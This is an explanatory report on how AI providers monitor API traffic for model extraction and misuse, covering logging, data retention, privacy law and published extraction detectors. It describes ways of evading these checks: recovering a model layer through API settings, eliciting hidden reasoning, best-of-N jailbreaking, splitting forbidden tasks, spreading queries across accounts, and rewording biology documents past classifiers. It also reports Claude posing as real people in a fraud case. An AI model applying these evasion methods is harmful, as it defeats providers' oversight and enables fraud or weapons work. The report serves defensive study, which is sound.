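# Monitoring access to deployed AI models for signs of extraction and misuse

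## What a model provider can observe and what it is guarding against

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their strongest AI models on servers they control and sell access over the internet. A customer's software sends a text prompt through the provider's application programming interface (API) and receives the model's answer. The customer never receives the model's parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Providers monitor access by recording how customers use the service and searching the records for signs of harm. They look mainly for model extraction, which is reproducing a model, or part of what it can do, from its answers to many queries, and for misuse, which is using the model for attacks, fraud or weapons work.

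Monitoring relies on signals, few of which are conclusive on their own. A signal is an observable feature of access that occurs more often, or less often, in harmful use than in ordinary use.

### One request, from key to answer

A provider's observation begins at sign-up, when a new customer typically gives an email address, a means of payment, and perhaps a phone number. The provider then issues an API key, a secret string that the customer's software attaches to every request. The key identifies the account to bill but not the person using it, and the identity on file may be unreliable. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes a trade in which some firms farm accounts in bulk, others supply phone numbers for sign-up checks, and others create fake credentials.

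The provider can see the IP address a request comes from, and with it a rough location and the network's owner. An address is an unreliable guide to who is behind a request, because one operator can use many addresses and many people can share one. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) acknowledges this weakness in his own data, public chat logs in which a scrambled address stands for an account. A request that comes through a reseller may show only the reseller's details. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory that the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September 2026, describes third-party aggregators that automatically obscure user metadata.

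The request also specifies which model to use, how long the answer may be, and which software tools the model may call. Some requests also include a setting that returns the probabilities behind each token (a word or piece of a word). Automated classifiers can check the prompt for forbidden subjects, and a monitoring system can convert the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar topics.

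The provider usually sees more of the model's output than the customer does. Many models write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text that comes before the answer, and providers usually hide it from customers or summarise it. The provider can also record the number of tokens, the time taken, and any refusal or error.

A provider can learn much from telemetry, the records a service keeps of its own use, without reading the text of any conversation. These records include times, token counts, network addresses and error codes. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' indicators of large-scale copying, which include use around the clock with no idle periods and new subscriptions that reach their maximum almost at once. An ordinary company that processes documents overnight could show both.

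Once an answer leaves its servers, the provider cannot see whether the customer reads it, publishes it or trains a rival model on it. Access monitoring therefore has to infer the customer's purpose from how they collect answers. Because of this limit, some researchers study the finished model instead. *Watermark Basins* (2026), for example, is about detecting copying there.

### Copying abilities and recovering parts

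Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and it is a standard technique. AI companies use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. It becomes adversarial distillation when someone does it to a provider's model without authorisation. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, set out the general form. An attacker with a budget of B queries sends prompts x₁ to x_N to the target model M, where N is at most B, and stores each prompt with its answer M(x). The attacker then chooses the copy M′ that minimises the total discrepancy

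Σ L(M′(xᵢ), M(xᵢ)),

where L measures how far the two answers differ. Nothing in this requires a break-in. Every step that touches the provider is an ordinary paid request, which is why the defence depends so heavily on noticing patterns.

Model extraction predates chatbots. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied services that sold predictions from much simpler models. One type, logistic regression, takes d input numbers x and returns a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), where the d weights in w and the constant β are secret. Since ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β, each answer gives one linear equation, and d + 1 answers are generally enough to solve for all the weights and the constant. The researchers copied two models on Amazon's service with 650 and 1,485 queries, and two decision trees on BigML's with 1,150 and 4,013. They had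 trained the target models in their own accounts, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. When only the predicted category was returned, without probabilities, some of the attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries but still worked.

Such equation-solving does not work on an entire large language model, and Zhao and colleagues judge complete recovery of parameters impractical at billions of parameters. But *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) shows that part of a model can be recovered. It reports extracting the final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under 20 dollars in total. That layer converts h internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which is far larger than h. The lists of scores can therefore vary in only h independent ways, so after slightly more than h lists,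 each new one is a combination of earlier ones. The point at which this happens reveals h. The same lists also reveal the layer itself, up to a linear transformation. The researchers reconstructed the scores using two API settings, one that returned token probabilities and another, the logit bias, that let customers raise or lower the chance of chosen tokens.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach a second layer and no immediate practical use for the first. The result matters here mainly because two innocuous settings exposed something the provider considered secret.

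Since then, the reported cases have mostly involved copying a model's behaviour rather than its parameters, and their scale has changed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges to three Chinese laboratories, and the September advisory named six companies. Google Cloud now advises any organisation that serves models to monitor API access for extraction.

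Reasoning traces are a particularly valuable target because they let a student model imitate every step of a solution to a mathematics problem, for example, rather than only the answer. *Watermark Basins* calls this dense supervision. Hiding the trace is only a partial defense, since a user can ask the model for a substitute. Anthropic found prompts that asked its model, Claude, to write out step by step the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer.

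Two public catalogues give these attacks common names. ATLAS, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, lists techniques against AI systems. Its entry *AI Model Inference API Access* covers the access itself, which can serve many kinds of attack, while *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* covers extracting private training data or the model. *Extract AI Model* is the specific technique of querying a model repeatedly and training another on the answers. *AI Intellectual Property Theft* describes the harm, which is that the thief gains unlimited use of the model without paying. These entries are more useful for naming attacks than for detecting them, because MITRE's companion catalogue of defences has not yet linked them to any digital traces that a defender could look for.

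*LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, from the software-security foundation OWASP, groups extraction with overloading a service and with "denial of wallet", running up unsustainable usage costs, because all of them depend on excessive, uncontrolled use. Its remedies include logging, limits on exposing token probabilities, and a cap on requests from any single source. The cap is a sensible defense against a careless attacker, but the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's figures were spread over about 24,000 accounts, roughly 670 each. A cap low enough to catch those accounts would also catch a great many paying customers.

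### Harmful use and other people's keys

Misusers want what the model's answers let them do, rather than a copy of the model. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases ranging from a network of fake dating apps to systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. Those responsible include suspected state groups, criminals and spyware vendors. Anthropic selected the most notable cases, so they show the range of misuse but not how often it occurs.

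Using someone else's key is a risk in itself and can also enable the other risks. The key's owner is billed for the thief's usage and comes under suspicion if the thief does harm. The provider's servers accept the thief's requests because the key is valid, but a change from the owner's usual behavior may reveal the theft, such as requests from a new country, use of a different model, or ten times the usual volume. Fraudulent accounts need different treatment because an account opened with a stolen credit card has no legitimate history for comparison. Stolen keys and fraudulent accounts can both supply a proxy network, a service that passes its customers' requests to a model through many accounts it controls.

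### Why one request is rarely enough

A single answer reveals little about a model, so extraction takes many queries. Tramèr and colleagues needed hundreds or thousands for very small models, and Carlini and colleagues put the number needed to recover babbage's final layer at up to 40 million. Distilling a narrow skill takes fewer queries than distilling a general model, but it still requires enough answers to form a dataset. Misuse usually takes repeated requests too. A fraud operation has to keep answering its victims, and an attacker who splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts has to submit all the parts. The exceptions are cases where one answer could do damage, such as an answer to a question about a weapon, and for those a classifier that judges each request separately is the right tool.

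In other cases, the evidence builds up across requests. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks for expert data analysis with complete, transparent reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, are hard to explain as ordinary business use. Khilar tested detection on real chat traffic by adding 50 coordinated accounts that each sent no more than a typical user. When the accounts drew on a set of generated mathematics problems, tests applied to one account at a time detected the campaign in at most 1% of weeks, compared with 93% for a test applied to groups of accounts. But the 50 accounts made up at least 14% of those he monitored, a far larger share than a real provider would face. At shares of 2.5% or below, he found no detector that was both reliable and powerful.

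His test also reacted to innocent coordination. It fired in about four weeks out of five when a few accounts ran a standard set of mathematics questions, as a customer comparing models might. Describing any detector therefore requires at least two numbers. The true positive rate is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. A third number, the base rate, is the share of all cases in the traffic that are harmful, whether or not the detector flags them. The following invented example has 10,000 accounts.

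| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful accounts | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless accounts | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |

The true positive rate is 9/10, or 90%. The false positive rate is 100/9,990, about 1%, and the base rate is 10/10,000, or 0.1%. Even so, 100 of the 109 flagged accounts are harmless, because almost all the accounts were harmless to begin with.

The effect of a false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as a case, which may be a request, an account or a traffic window (a batch of queries that the provider judges together). Khilar's target of 1% applies to whole weeks, so it allows about one false alarm in two years. The same rate applied to each of a million accounts would put 10,000 innocent customers under suspicion. For this reason, *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), which calibrates its detector on harmless traffic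 alone, recommends cautious thresholds, human review before enforcement and a clear way to appeal.

### Two meanings of operations security

People who run online services often use "operations security" to mean the everyday work of watching a live system and responding to attacks. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) covers this work. In one example, an attacker sends about 50,000 legal scenarios to a specialised LLM-based legal adviser and trains a cheaper model on the replies.

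The older meaning of operations security comes from the US military, which developed the discipline during the Vietnam War. *Operations security (OPSEC)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as denying adversaries information about capabilities and intentions by protecting evidence that is generally not classified. It has five steps: identify critical information, analyse threats, analyse vulnerabilities, assess risks and apply countermeasures. The military doctrine applies quite well to a served model.

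Under *Joint Publication 3-13.3* (2012), planners begin by listing critical information so that they protect only what matters. A model provider's list would include the weights, the reasoning traces, any ability that rivals lack, and the thresholds of its own detectors. It can also include small facts. After Carlini and colleagues found the internal width of gpt-3.5-turbo, OpenAI confirmed that the number was correct and asked them not to publish it.

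Threat analysis examines who the adversaries are, what they want, what they already know, how they collect information and whom they share it with. A rival laboratory wants good answers in bulk, a fraudster wants a dependable tool, and a reseller wants cheap access that it can sell to either. The question of sharing is easy to overlook but probably the most useful for a provider, because a proxy network can mix all three adversaries in the same accounts.

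Under the doctrine, a vulnerability exists when an adversary can collect critical information, interpret it correctly and act on it in time. The two API settings together create such a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues found their attack ten times cheaper when they could use both. Risk assessment then weighs the harm against the burden of preventing it, and a measure fails if its burden exceeds the harm it averts. Removing the logit bias would have blocked the attack but also broken legitimate uses of the setting. Forbidding the two settings in the same request disrupts customers less and still makes the attack more expensive.

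The doctrine warns that the last step, applying countermeasures, can itself give information away. Carlini and colleagues found a clear example in a possible defence that limits how many logit-bias queries a customer may make about any one prompt. If the provider derives the limit from the model's secret width, anyone who finds the limit also learns the width.

The analogy is limited because an army can hide its preparations altogether, whereas a provider has to give customers answers, which are what a copier needs. A provider can conceal a layer or a reasoning trace but not the whole service, so it also has to notice who is collecting answers. Its adversaries practise operations security too. Help Net Security reports that the operators of copying campaigns remove identifying information from requests and distribute them over pools of premium accounts, so a provider that relies on a single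 kind of record can easily lose track of them.

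## Choosing what to record and how long to keep it

A monitoring team can search only the records its service has kept, so deciding what to record comes before choosing a detector. That decision also affects privacy, because most customers in the logs have done nothing wrong. Providers can record sign-up and payment details, network and device data, request metadata, the text of prompts and responses, and readings of the model's internal activations.

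### From the sign-up form to the model's activations

Sign-up and payment records identify people directly but don't show what they asked the model. They show how old an account is, who supposedly owns it, and whether it shares a card or phone number with other accounts. They cost almost nothing to store, though asking for more proof of identity puts off honest customers. Each detail is easy to fake, but people who fake many accounts tend to reuse details. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. It had been opened with a randomly generated email address shortly before use. The address alone would have proved little, since many people use such addresses for privacy.

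Network and device records include the IP address, the network's owner, cookies and the customer's software version. They are cheap to store, but an address is easy to change. In another of Anthropic's cases, a researcher in a country where the company does not offer Claude rented a server in the United States. An address that recurs is more informative. For example, investigators traced logins for the account with the random email address to proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. The privacy risk is moderate, because months of addresses can show where a person lives, works and travels.

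Request metadata covers times, models, token counts, settings, tool calls and errors. It costs little to keep, and is harder to fake than other account records because anyone copying a model needs the tokens. They can slow down or spread the work over many accounts, but the provider still counts every answer they collect. Metadata is more useful alongside payment records. The NSA, CISA and FBI, for instance, advise providers to monitor the ratio of subscriptions to usage. Metadata is less intrusive than the text of prompts and answers, although a burst of late-night requests from a law firm might hint at a pending deal. OpenAI classes metadata and usage data that contain no customer content as "system data", and exempts them from its promise to store a customer's data in a chosen region.

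The text of requests and answers reveals the most about a customer's purpose, and it lets investigators reread old conversations in light of new ones. A request and answer totalling 3,000 tokens take up about 12 kilobytes, so a million such exchanges a day for 30 days would fill about 360 gigabytes. Protecting the text costs more than storing it, since it may contain trade secrets, medical details and information about people who never dealt with the provider. Text can also mislead. In the network of fake dating apps that Anthropic found, Claude posed as real people, but the operator's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange showed how the business made money.

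Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. A probe is a small classifier, such as a logistic regression, that turns them into a score using weights the provider learns from labelled examples. A probe may pick up a dangerous subject even when the wording avoids the usual terms. It also adds little computation, because the model produces the activations anyway, so it is well suited to first-stage screening. If a model has 8,192 activations per token at one layer, storing them at two bytes each for the same 3,000-token exchange would take about 49 megabytes, some 4,000 times as much as the text. Raw activations may also expose some of the text they derive from, so they need similar protection. A provider would normally keep only the score, which exposes far less. Customers cannot set the score directly, but they can reword a prompt to try to lower it.

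### Where the records stop

The best-known gap is zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not store a customer's prompts and responses. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that the company's original version, now called Legacy ZDR, stores neither after the API returns its answer. The provider still processes the text and can run a classifier on it, and Anthropic keeps the classifier's results. But the provider cannot go back and compare one request with another. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks for these customers assess each interaction individually.

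Records can also be split between companies when a model is sold through another company's cloud. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or one version of Google's service, the cloud company, not Anthropic, is the data processor, meaning it handles data on the customer's behalf. Any retained text stays in the cloud company's environment, so if an operator has one account at Anthropic and another on Bedrock, each company holds part of the record. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that copying campaigns exploit this by switching automatically to another route when a provider blocks one.

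Aggregators, which sell access to many models through one interface, can have a legitimate reason to remove their users' details, since those users want privacy. The provider then sees one very large customer sending requests at all hours on every subject, which makes the usual signs of abuse hard to distinguish from the aggregator's ordinary traffic.

One of Anthropic's September cases involves several of these gaps. In May 2026 the company's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus to spread more easily and evade immunity. The investigation led to a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform routed its traffic through US infrastructure and used a zero-retention service to hide the content. Its developers also used Claude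 to help build it, through resellers and fake accounts outside the zero-retention channel.

Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, but the operator returned within days. The platform's users kept reaching Claude through zero-retention partners. Claude later helped edit documents about the chikungunya research, which now described the changes to the virus as a loss of function rather than a gain. Anthropic concludes that protecting advanced biological capabilities requires checks on who the customer is and "the rudimentary observability provided by data retention".

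The case supports that argument in part. A classifier that judged requests one at a time first flagged the activity, and Anthropic has evidence that it blocked every exchange connected with the original application. Stored records probably mattered more in working out what the platform was and whom it served, which would have been difficult if the developers had stayed inside the zero-retention channel. As the reworded documents show, a classifier can also miss work that an investigator with the history would recognise. But retention did not keep the operator out. Outside readers can do little to check the account. Anthropic shared its findings with affected AI laboratories and government authorities, but its public report withholds the names of the institutions and countries. The report does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

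### Finding patterns without reading individual chats

Anthropic had already tried to learn from conversations without having staff read them. Its Clio system (*Clio*, 2024) turns a large set of chats into summaries of what groups of users are doing.

Suppose a user writes that she runs a clinic in Leeds and wants 50 five-star reviews. In Clio, a language model first extracts a facet, a short description of one attribute of the chat that leaves out identifying details. The facet here might be "write fake positive reviews for a health business". The system converts each facet into an embedding and groups similar ones into clusters. A model then summarizes each cluster, and the system drops clusters with too few chats or users. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of too few. Finally, a model grades each summary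 for privacy from 1, for direct identifiers such as names, to 5, for general details only. An analyst might see that there were 600 requests for fake reviews without seeing the clinic or the city.

Clio's main advantage is that nobody has to specify the pattern in advance. Its clustering can reveal a review-writing scheme that a weapons classifier would miss, provided the scheme is large enough. Its main weakness is that it hides clusters below a minimum size. If the minimum were 50 chats, the analyst would never see a cluster of 40 in which one group plans something dangerous. Clio therefore suits common or coordinated abuse better than rare, severe cases. It also needs the text to be kept long enough to extract the facets. To ban anyone, an investigator needs a way to trace the cluster back to accounts, which gives up some of the anonymity.

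*Clio* acknowledges two remaining privacy risks. Identifying details could survive several stages if the safeguards fail in the same way, and a summary could expose a community without naming any of its members. As with other kinds of anonymised data, the size rule hides a person in a cluster of 50 chats only if the other 49 really come from other people. Someone who can submit chats may be able to supply many of those 49. Counting users as well as chats helps if fake accounts are hard to open.

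In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic introduced systems designed to flag misuse within a single customer's traffic without showing the text to company staff. The systems grew out of a dispute over how long to keep that text.

### Current periods and the law behind them

The usual retention period is thirty days, but the exceptions are just as important. The periods below come from the companies' own pages, including Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Covered Models are Anthropic's most capable models, the Mythos and Fable families from version 5 onward.

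| Arrangement | Prompts and responses | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API, standard | Deleted within 30 days | Flagged text up to 2 years; safety scores for flagged chats up to 7 years |
| Anthropic, Legacy ZDR | Not stored after the answer | Flagged sessions up to 2 years; Covered Models need special authorisation |
| Anthropic, Covered Models | 30 days, since 9 June 2026 | Longer if flagged or if the law requires it |
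| OpenAI API, standard | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Longer if the law requires it or to protect OpenAI or others from harm |
| OpenAI, ZDR | Excluded from those logs | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material; "Safety Retention" |

Anthropic's standard service keeps data for at most 30 days. Anthropic tells developers that by default it keeps no conversation content, except for Covered Models. OpenAI reserves a power called Safety Retention for investigating or preventing severe risks. After notifying a customer with zero data retention (ZDR) in writing, it can withdraw ZDR for particular models, then keep and read whatever its classifiers flag. Some features also store data as part of how they work. For example, OpenAI keeps uploaded files until someone deletes them, even under ZDR. Google sets its own conditions for zero retention on its Gemini services, according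 to Business Standard's *AI firms sharpen privacy pitch as enterprises demand control over data*.

Under its two longer retention periods, Anthropic can keep a safety score for five years after deleting the flagged text. During that time, nobody can check whether the classifier was right.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to collect personal data for a specified purpose, collect no more than it needs, and keep it no longer than necessary. Fraud prevention and network security count as legitimate interests under the GDPR, so a provider has a basis for keeping security logs but must still justify how long it keeps them. The regulation still applies when codes replace names if the company can link the codes back to people, so scrambled account numbers are usually not anonymous in law.

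Other rules permit or require retention. HIPAA, the US law on health information, does not require immediate deletion, and Anthropic offers an arrangement that relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs instead. US law also requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, which is why OpenAI keeps flagged images even for zero-retention customers.

### The dispute over longer retention

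Anthropic's security case for retaining data starts with attacks that can't be detected from a single request. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns also become visible only across many requests. In one case from the September threat report, criminals used a company's stolen API key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. A 30-day record could hold the whole episode, while a seven-day record would hold about a third of it at any time.

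No retention period is long enough to detect every attacker. Someone who sends one revealing request a day leaves 30 in a 30-day window, but one request a week leaves only four or five. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic argues for "a meaningful period of time" without showing that it has to be 30 days. This is a gap in the argument, especially under a law that requires the period to be necessary.

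Customers in regulated industries mostly accepted the security reasoning but still could not use the models. Adding Anthropic to the companies that stored their data meant notifying clients, rewriting contracts and meeting internal rules on sensitive material. Many must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Help Net Security concludes that these customers objected only to who would do the reviewing.

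A broader privacy objection is that stored text can leak, and customers cannot check whether a provider has deleted it. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, reports that the security company Dragos sent nearly two million bait prompts to AI services and detected three breached providers. Thieves tested stolen cloud keys from the prompts within hours. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for keeping such secrets out of prompts, so he has an interest in the conclusion that zero retention is a promise rather than a control. The objection is still strong, and it counts against both longer retention and relying on anyone's assurance that retention is zero.

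In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests while the customer controls the storage. Anthropic followed with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November. The records stay in the customer's own cloud account for 30 days, and the customer holds the encryption keys. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that Anthropic's software scans them from time to time, for 15 minutes at a stretch. The records can include the model's reasoning as well as prompts and responses, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), and the customer's own staff cannot read them directly.

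When a scan finds something, it produces a "Safety Case", which, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, contains a harm category, a status and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team reviews those transcripts and reports back. Anthropic receives monitoring metadata but not their text.

These systems meet most of the customers' objections and shift the dispute from whether anyone should keep the text to who should hold it. They work best when the customer is the victim, as with a stolen key or an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, and less well when the customer is responsible for the misuse. If the research platform's zero-retention partner had used such a system, the partner would have reviewed the transcripts itself, and Anthropic would have had to decide whether to act based on an alert and some metadata. Linking misuse across several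 customers is even harder, because each customer's text is in a separate locked store.

Individuals have less choice. Anthropic offers the new safeguards only to eligible organisations, and neither company offers zero retention on its consumer plans.

### One log record, with and without its text

The following record is invented, but a provider could produce one like it for every request.

| Field | Example | What it helps to reveal |
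|---|---|---|
| Time | 18 November 2026, 03:12:07 UTC | Use without idle periods |
| Account and key | Scrambled codes; account three days old | Sudden heavy use; stolen keys |
| Payment | Scrambled card code, shared with four other accounts | A common operator |
| Network | Scrambled address; rented server in the US | Shared or unusual infrastructure |
| Route | Direct API | Which company holds the other records |
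| Model and settings | Strongest model; maximum answer length | Interest in long, high-quality answers |
| Size | 410 tokens in, 2,600 out | Volume collected |
| Outcome | Completed in 41 seconds; no refusal or error | Repeated probing of safeguards |
| Safety scores | Cyber 0.04; biology 0.01; reasoning extraction 0.62; classifier version | Harmful content |
| Opening code | Code computed from the first 200 tokens | Reuse of the same instructions |
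| Text | Link to a separate encrypted file; deletion after 30 days | Subject, purpose and context |

The provider keeps the text in a separate file so that staff can study usage without opening it and the provider can delete it without losing the rest. The scrambled codes need a secret key because, without one, anyone could scramble every possible IP address and look for matches.

Suppose the account sends 1,400 such requests a day, about one a minute, and the other four accounts do the same. Together they collect 18.2 million tokens of answers daily. With the text field removed, a monitoring team could still see that the accounts were new, ran at full volume around the clock, shared a payment card and used the same opening instructions. The team could suspect bulk collection but not prove it, because a company that had just moved its invoice processing to five departmental accounts could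 leave the same records. Reading the text for a few minutes would probably show which explanation was right.

Stolen keys would remain about as easy to detect, because metadata shows changes in country, model or volume. The opening code would catch only exact repetition, because changing one word produces a different code. The provider could compare the subjects of prompts only if it had saved an embedding or a Clio-style facet before deletion, and both carry some of the content that deletion was meant to remove.

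Misuse in small steps would be hardest to detect, because an attacker who divides a forbidden task into harmless-looking requests can leave a record of low safety scores, modest token counts and ordinary working hours. If the score of 0.62 for reasoning extraction were a mistake, neither the customer nor the provider could use the provider's records to show it.

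## Testing a stream of queries for model extraction

A provider can use the text of an account's requests, or embeddings of that text, to test whether the account is collecting answers to copy the model. Researchers have published such tests since 2017, mostly for models that classify images or rows of data. Each test relies on an assumption about how someone copying a model behaves, and several of those assumptions fail for language models.

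### Estimating what a user has learned

*Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) describes a monitor that tries to measure the theft of decision trees directly. Decision trees are models that reach a prediction through a series of simple questions about the input. For each user, the monitor trains a tree on that user's queries and the model's answers. It then checks how well this tree classifies a validation set, which consists of labelled cases from the model's owner.

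The measure is based on entropy. If the cases in a set S fall into classes with shares pᵢ, the entropy of S is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero when every case belongs to the same class. A tree T divides S among its end points, or leaves, into subsets S₁, S₂ and so on. Its information gain is the resulting fall in entropy:

IG(S, T) = Entropy(S) − Σ (|Sₗ| / |S|) · Entropy(Sₗ)

The user's "extraction status" is the information gain of the monitor's tree as a percentage of the gain of the owner's tree. Suppose the validation set holds four approved loans and four refused ones, so its entropy is 1 bit. The owner's tree separates them perfectly, for a gain of 1 bit. If the monitor's tree, built from the user's queries, puts three approvals and one refusal in one leaf and the reverse in the other, each leaf has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The gain is then 0.19 bits, and the status is 19%. The owner gets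 a warning when the status passes a chosen threshold.

A version that needs fewer resources stores only the lowest and highest value of each input that the user has tried in each leaf. These limits define a box for each leaf, and the monitor calculates how much of the model's input space the boxes cover. With numerical inputs, a leaf of a decision tree is itself a box, so two queries at opposite corners reveal everything between them. This isn't guaranteed for other kinds of model, whose regions have irregular shapes.

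The monitor can assess groups of users as well as individuals. Checking every group of five among 1,000 users would take more than 8 trillion calculations, so the monitor starts with the user who has learned most and repeatedly adds whoever raises the group's total most, which takes about 5,000 calculations. In one test, ten users each ran a known attack on decision trees. After 1,000 queries from each, the status was 28% for the best-informed user, 51% for the best three together and 69% for the best five.

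This approach assumes very little about how an attacker chooses queries, but an honest user who sends many queries also learns a lot about the model. Kesarwani and colleagues simulated only attackers, so their results include no false positive rate. *FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of the monitor on image classifiers and found that it gave high scores to harmless clients and low scores to two attacks that used synthetic images. For a large language model, the method would require the provider to train a copy of its own model for every customer.

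### Unnatural distances between queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) looked at the distances between queries. Someone copying a model with only a few genuine images could make more by altering them in steps of a controlled size, and the same distances would keep recurring.

PRADA judges one client's stream at a time. For each new image, it finds the distance to the nearest earlier image that the model put in the same class. To save memory, it compares the new image only with a well-spread subset of the earlier ones. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards any that lie over three standard deviations from the mean and computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, which measures how closely a set of numbers follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution:

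W = (Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the mean, and the constants aᵢ come from the values expected in a normal sample. W lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means a poor fit. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold δ.

The test therefore assumes that the distances are roughly normally distributed for honest clients and not for attackers. The researchers justify the assumption about honest clients by noting that the distance between two random points in a bounded space is almost normally distributed. But PRADA uses the distance to the nearest earlier point, which is a different quantity, so its assumption rests on how honest queries behaved in the datasets tested.

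With its threshold δ set to 0.96, PRADA detected three attacks on a model that reads handwritten digits after 120 to 5,560 queries and raised no false alarms. On a road-sign model, a threshold of 0.87 gave no false alarms but missed one of four attacks. Raising it to 0.94 caught that attack but produced many false alarms for a simulated car that photographed each sign repeatedly as it approached. The paper's main claim, that PRADA detects all prior attacks without false positives, still holds because the missed attack was a new one the researchers had devised themselves. They also estimated that an attacker who knew the threshold could avoid detection by adding three to ten times as many useless queries.

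SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner published in 2021, looks for a similar pattern by using a trained encoder to find near-duplicate images and counting the similar pairs within an account. According to the summary in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, SEAT flagged fewer than 0.05% of harmless accounts in the original tests on 13 sets of image queries. Attackers who adapted to SEAT needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

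### Distance from the training data

Someone extracting a model can avoid sending near-duplicate images by using unrelated photographs from the web. Later tests therefore compared each account's images with the model's training data.

*Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes VarDetect, which assumes that honest customers send images like the training data and attackers do not. VarDetect first trains a network to compress images into short lists of numbers, and to place the provider's own images in one region and noisy versions of them in another. It then keeps each account's last 100 queries and measures how far their compressed forms lie from those of the training data. On three image tasks, a distance threshold of 0.5 flagged three kinds of attacker and passed two kinds of honest user, including one that sent classes of object absent from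 the training data.

Pal and colleagues also used VarDetect to block attackers automatically, at a stricter threshold of 0.25. Blocking reduced the accuracy of a copied road-sign classifier from 94% to 7% when the attacker used unrelated photographs. It was much less effective when the attacker copied a clothing classifier using altered versions of a few genuine images. That copy reached 75.5% accuracy, compared with 84.7% without the defence. VarDetect caught nearly all attackers when malicious queries made up 15% of their stream, but it missed attacks on the clothing model when the share was 5%.

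Yao and colleagues' detector, FDINet, measures how far a query lies from typical training images at several layers of the protected model. A classifier uses these distances to assess each query, and FDINet averages the results over 50 or 500 queries from one client. With 50 queries, it detected 80% to 100% of attacks across six methods and four tasks, with a false positive rate of at most 4.1%. PRADA detected no attacks in the same comparison, but the test was hardly fair because PRADA is designed to collect more than 100 distances before checking for an attack.

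FDINet also checks whether two clients are colluding by comparing their distances, and treats them as colluding if a statistical test finds no significant difference. This is weak evidence of collusion, because the test can miss a difference when there is too little data, and two hospitals that send the same kind of scan could look alike for innocent reasons. The reported accuracy of over 91% comes from a simulated service with 100 clients, each sending 50,000 queries.

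Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, refined the comparison by making it separately for each class. Their method describes the training images in class c by their mean features μᵣ and covariance matrix Σᵣ (which records how the features vary together), and the account's recent queries in that class by μₐ and Σₐ. The discrepancy is

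d_c = ‖μᵣ − μₐ‖² + tr[Σᵣ + Σₐ − 2(ΣᵣΣₐ)^½],

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature this reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the training images of cats have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an account's have mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, the discrepancy is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. The method weights each class by its share of the account's queries and adds up the results. Comparing class by class matters for customers who use only part of a model, because someone who sends nothing but cats would look very odd beside a training set with ten kinds of animal.

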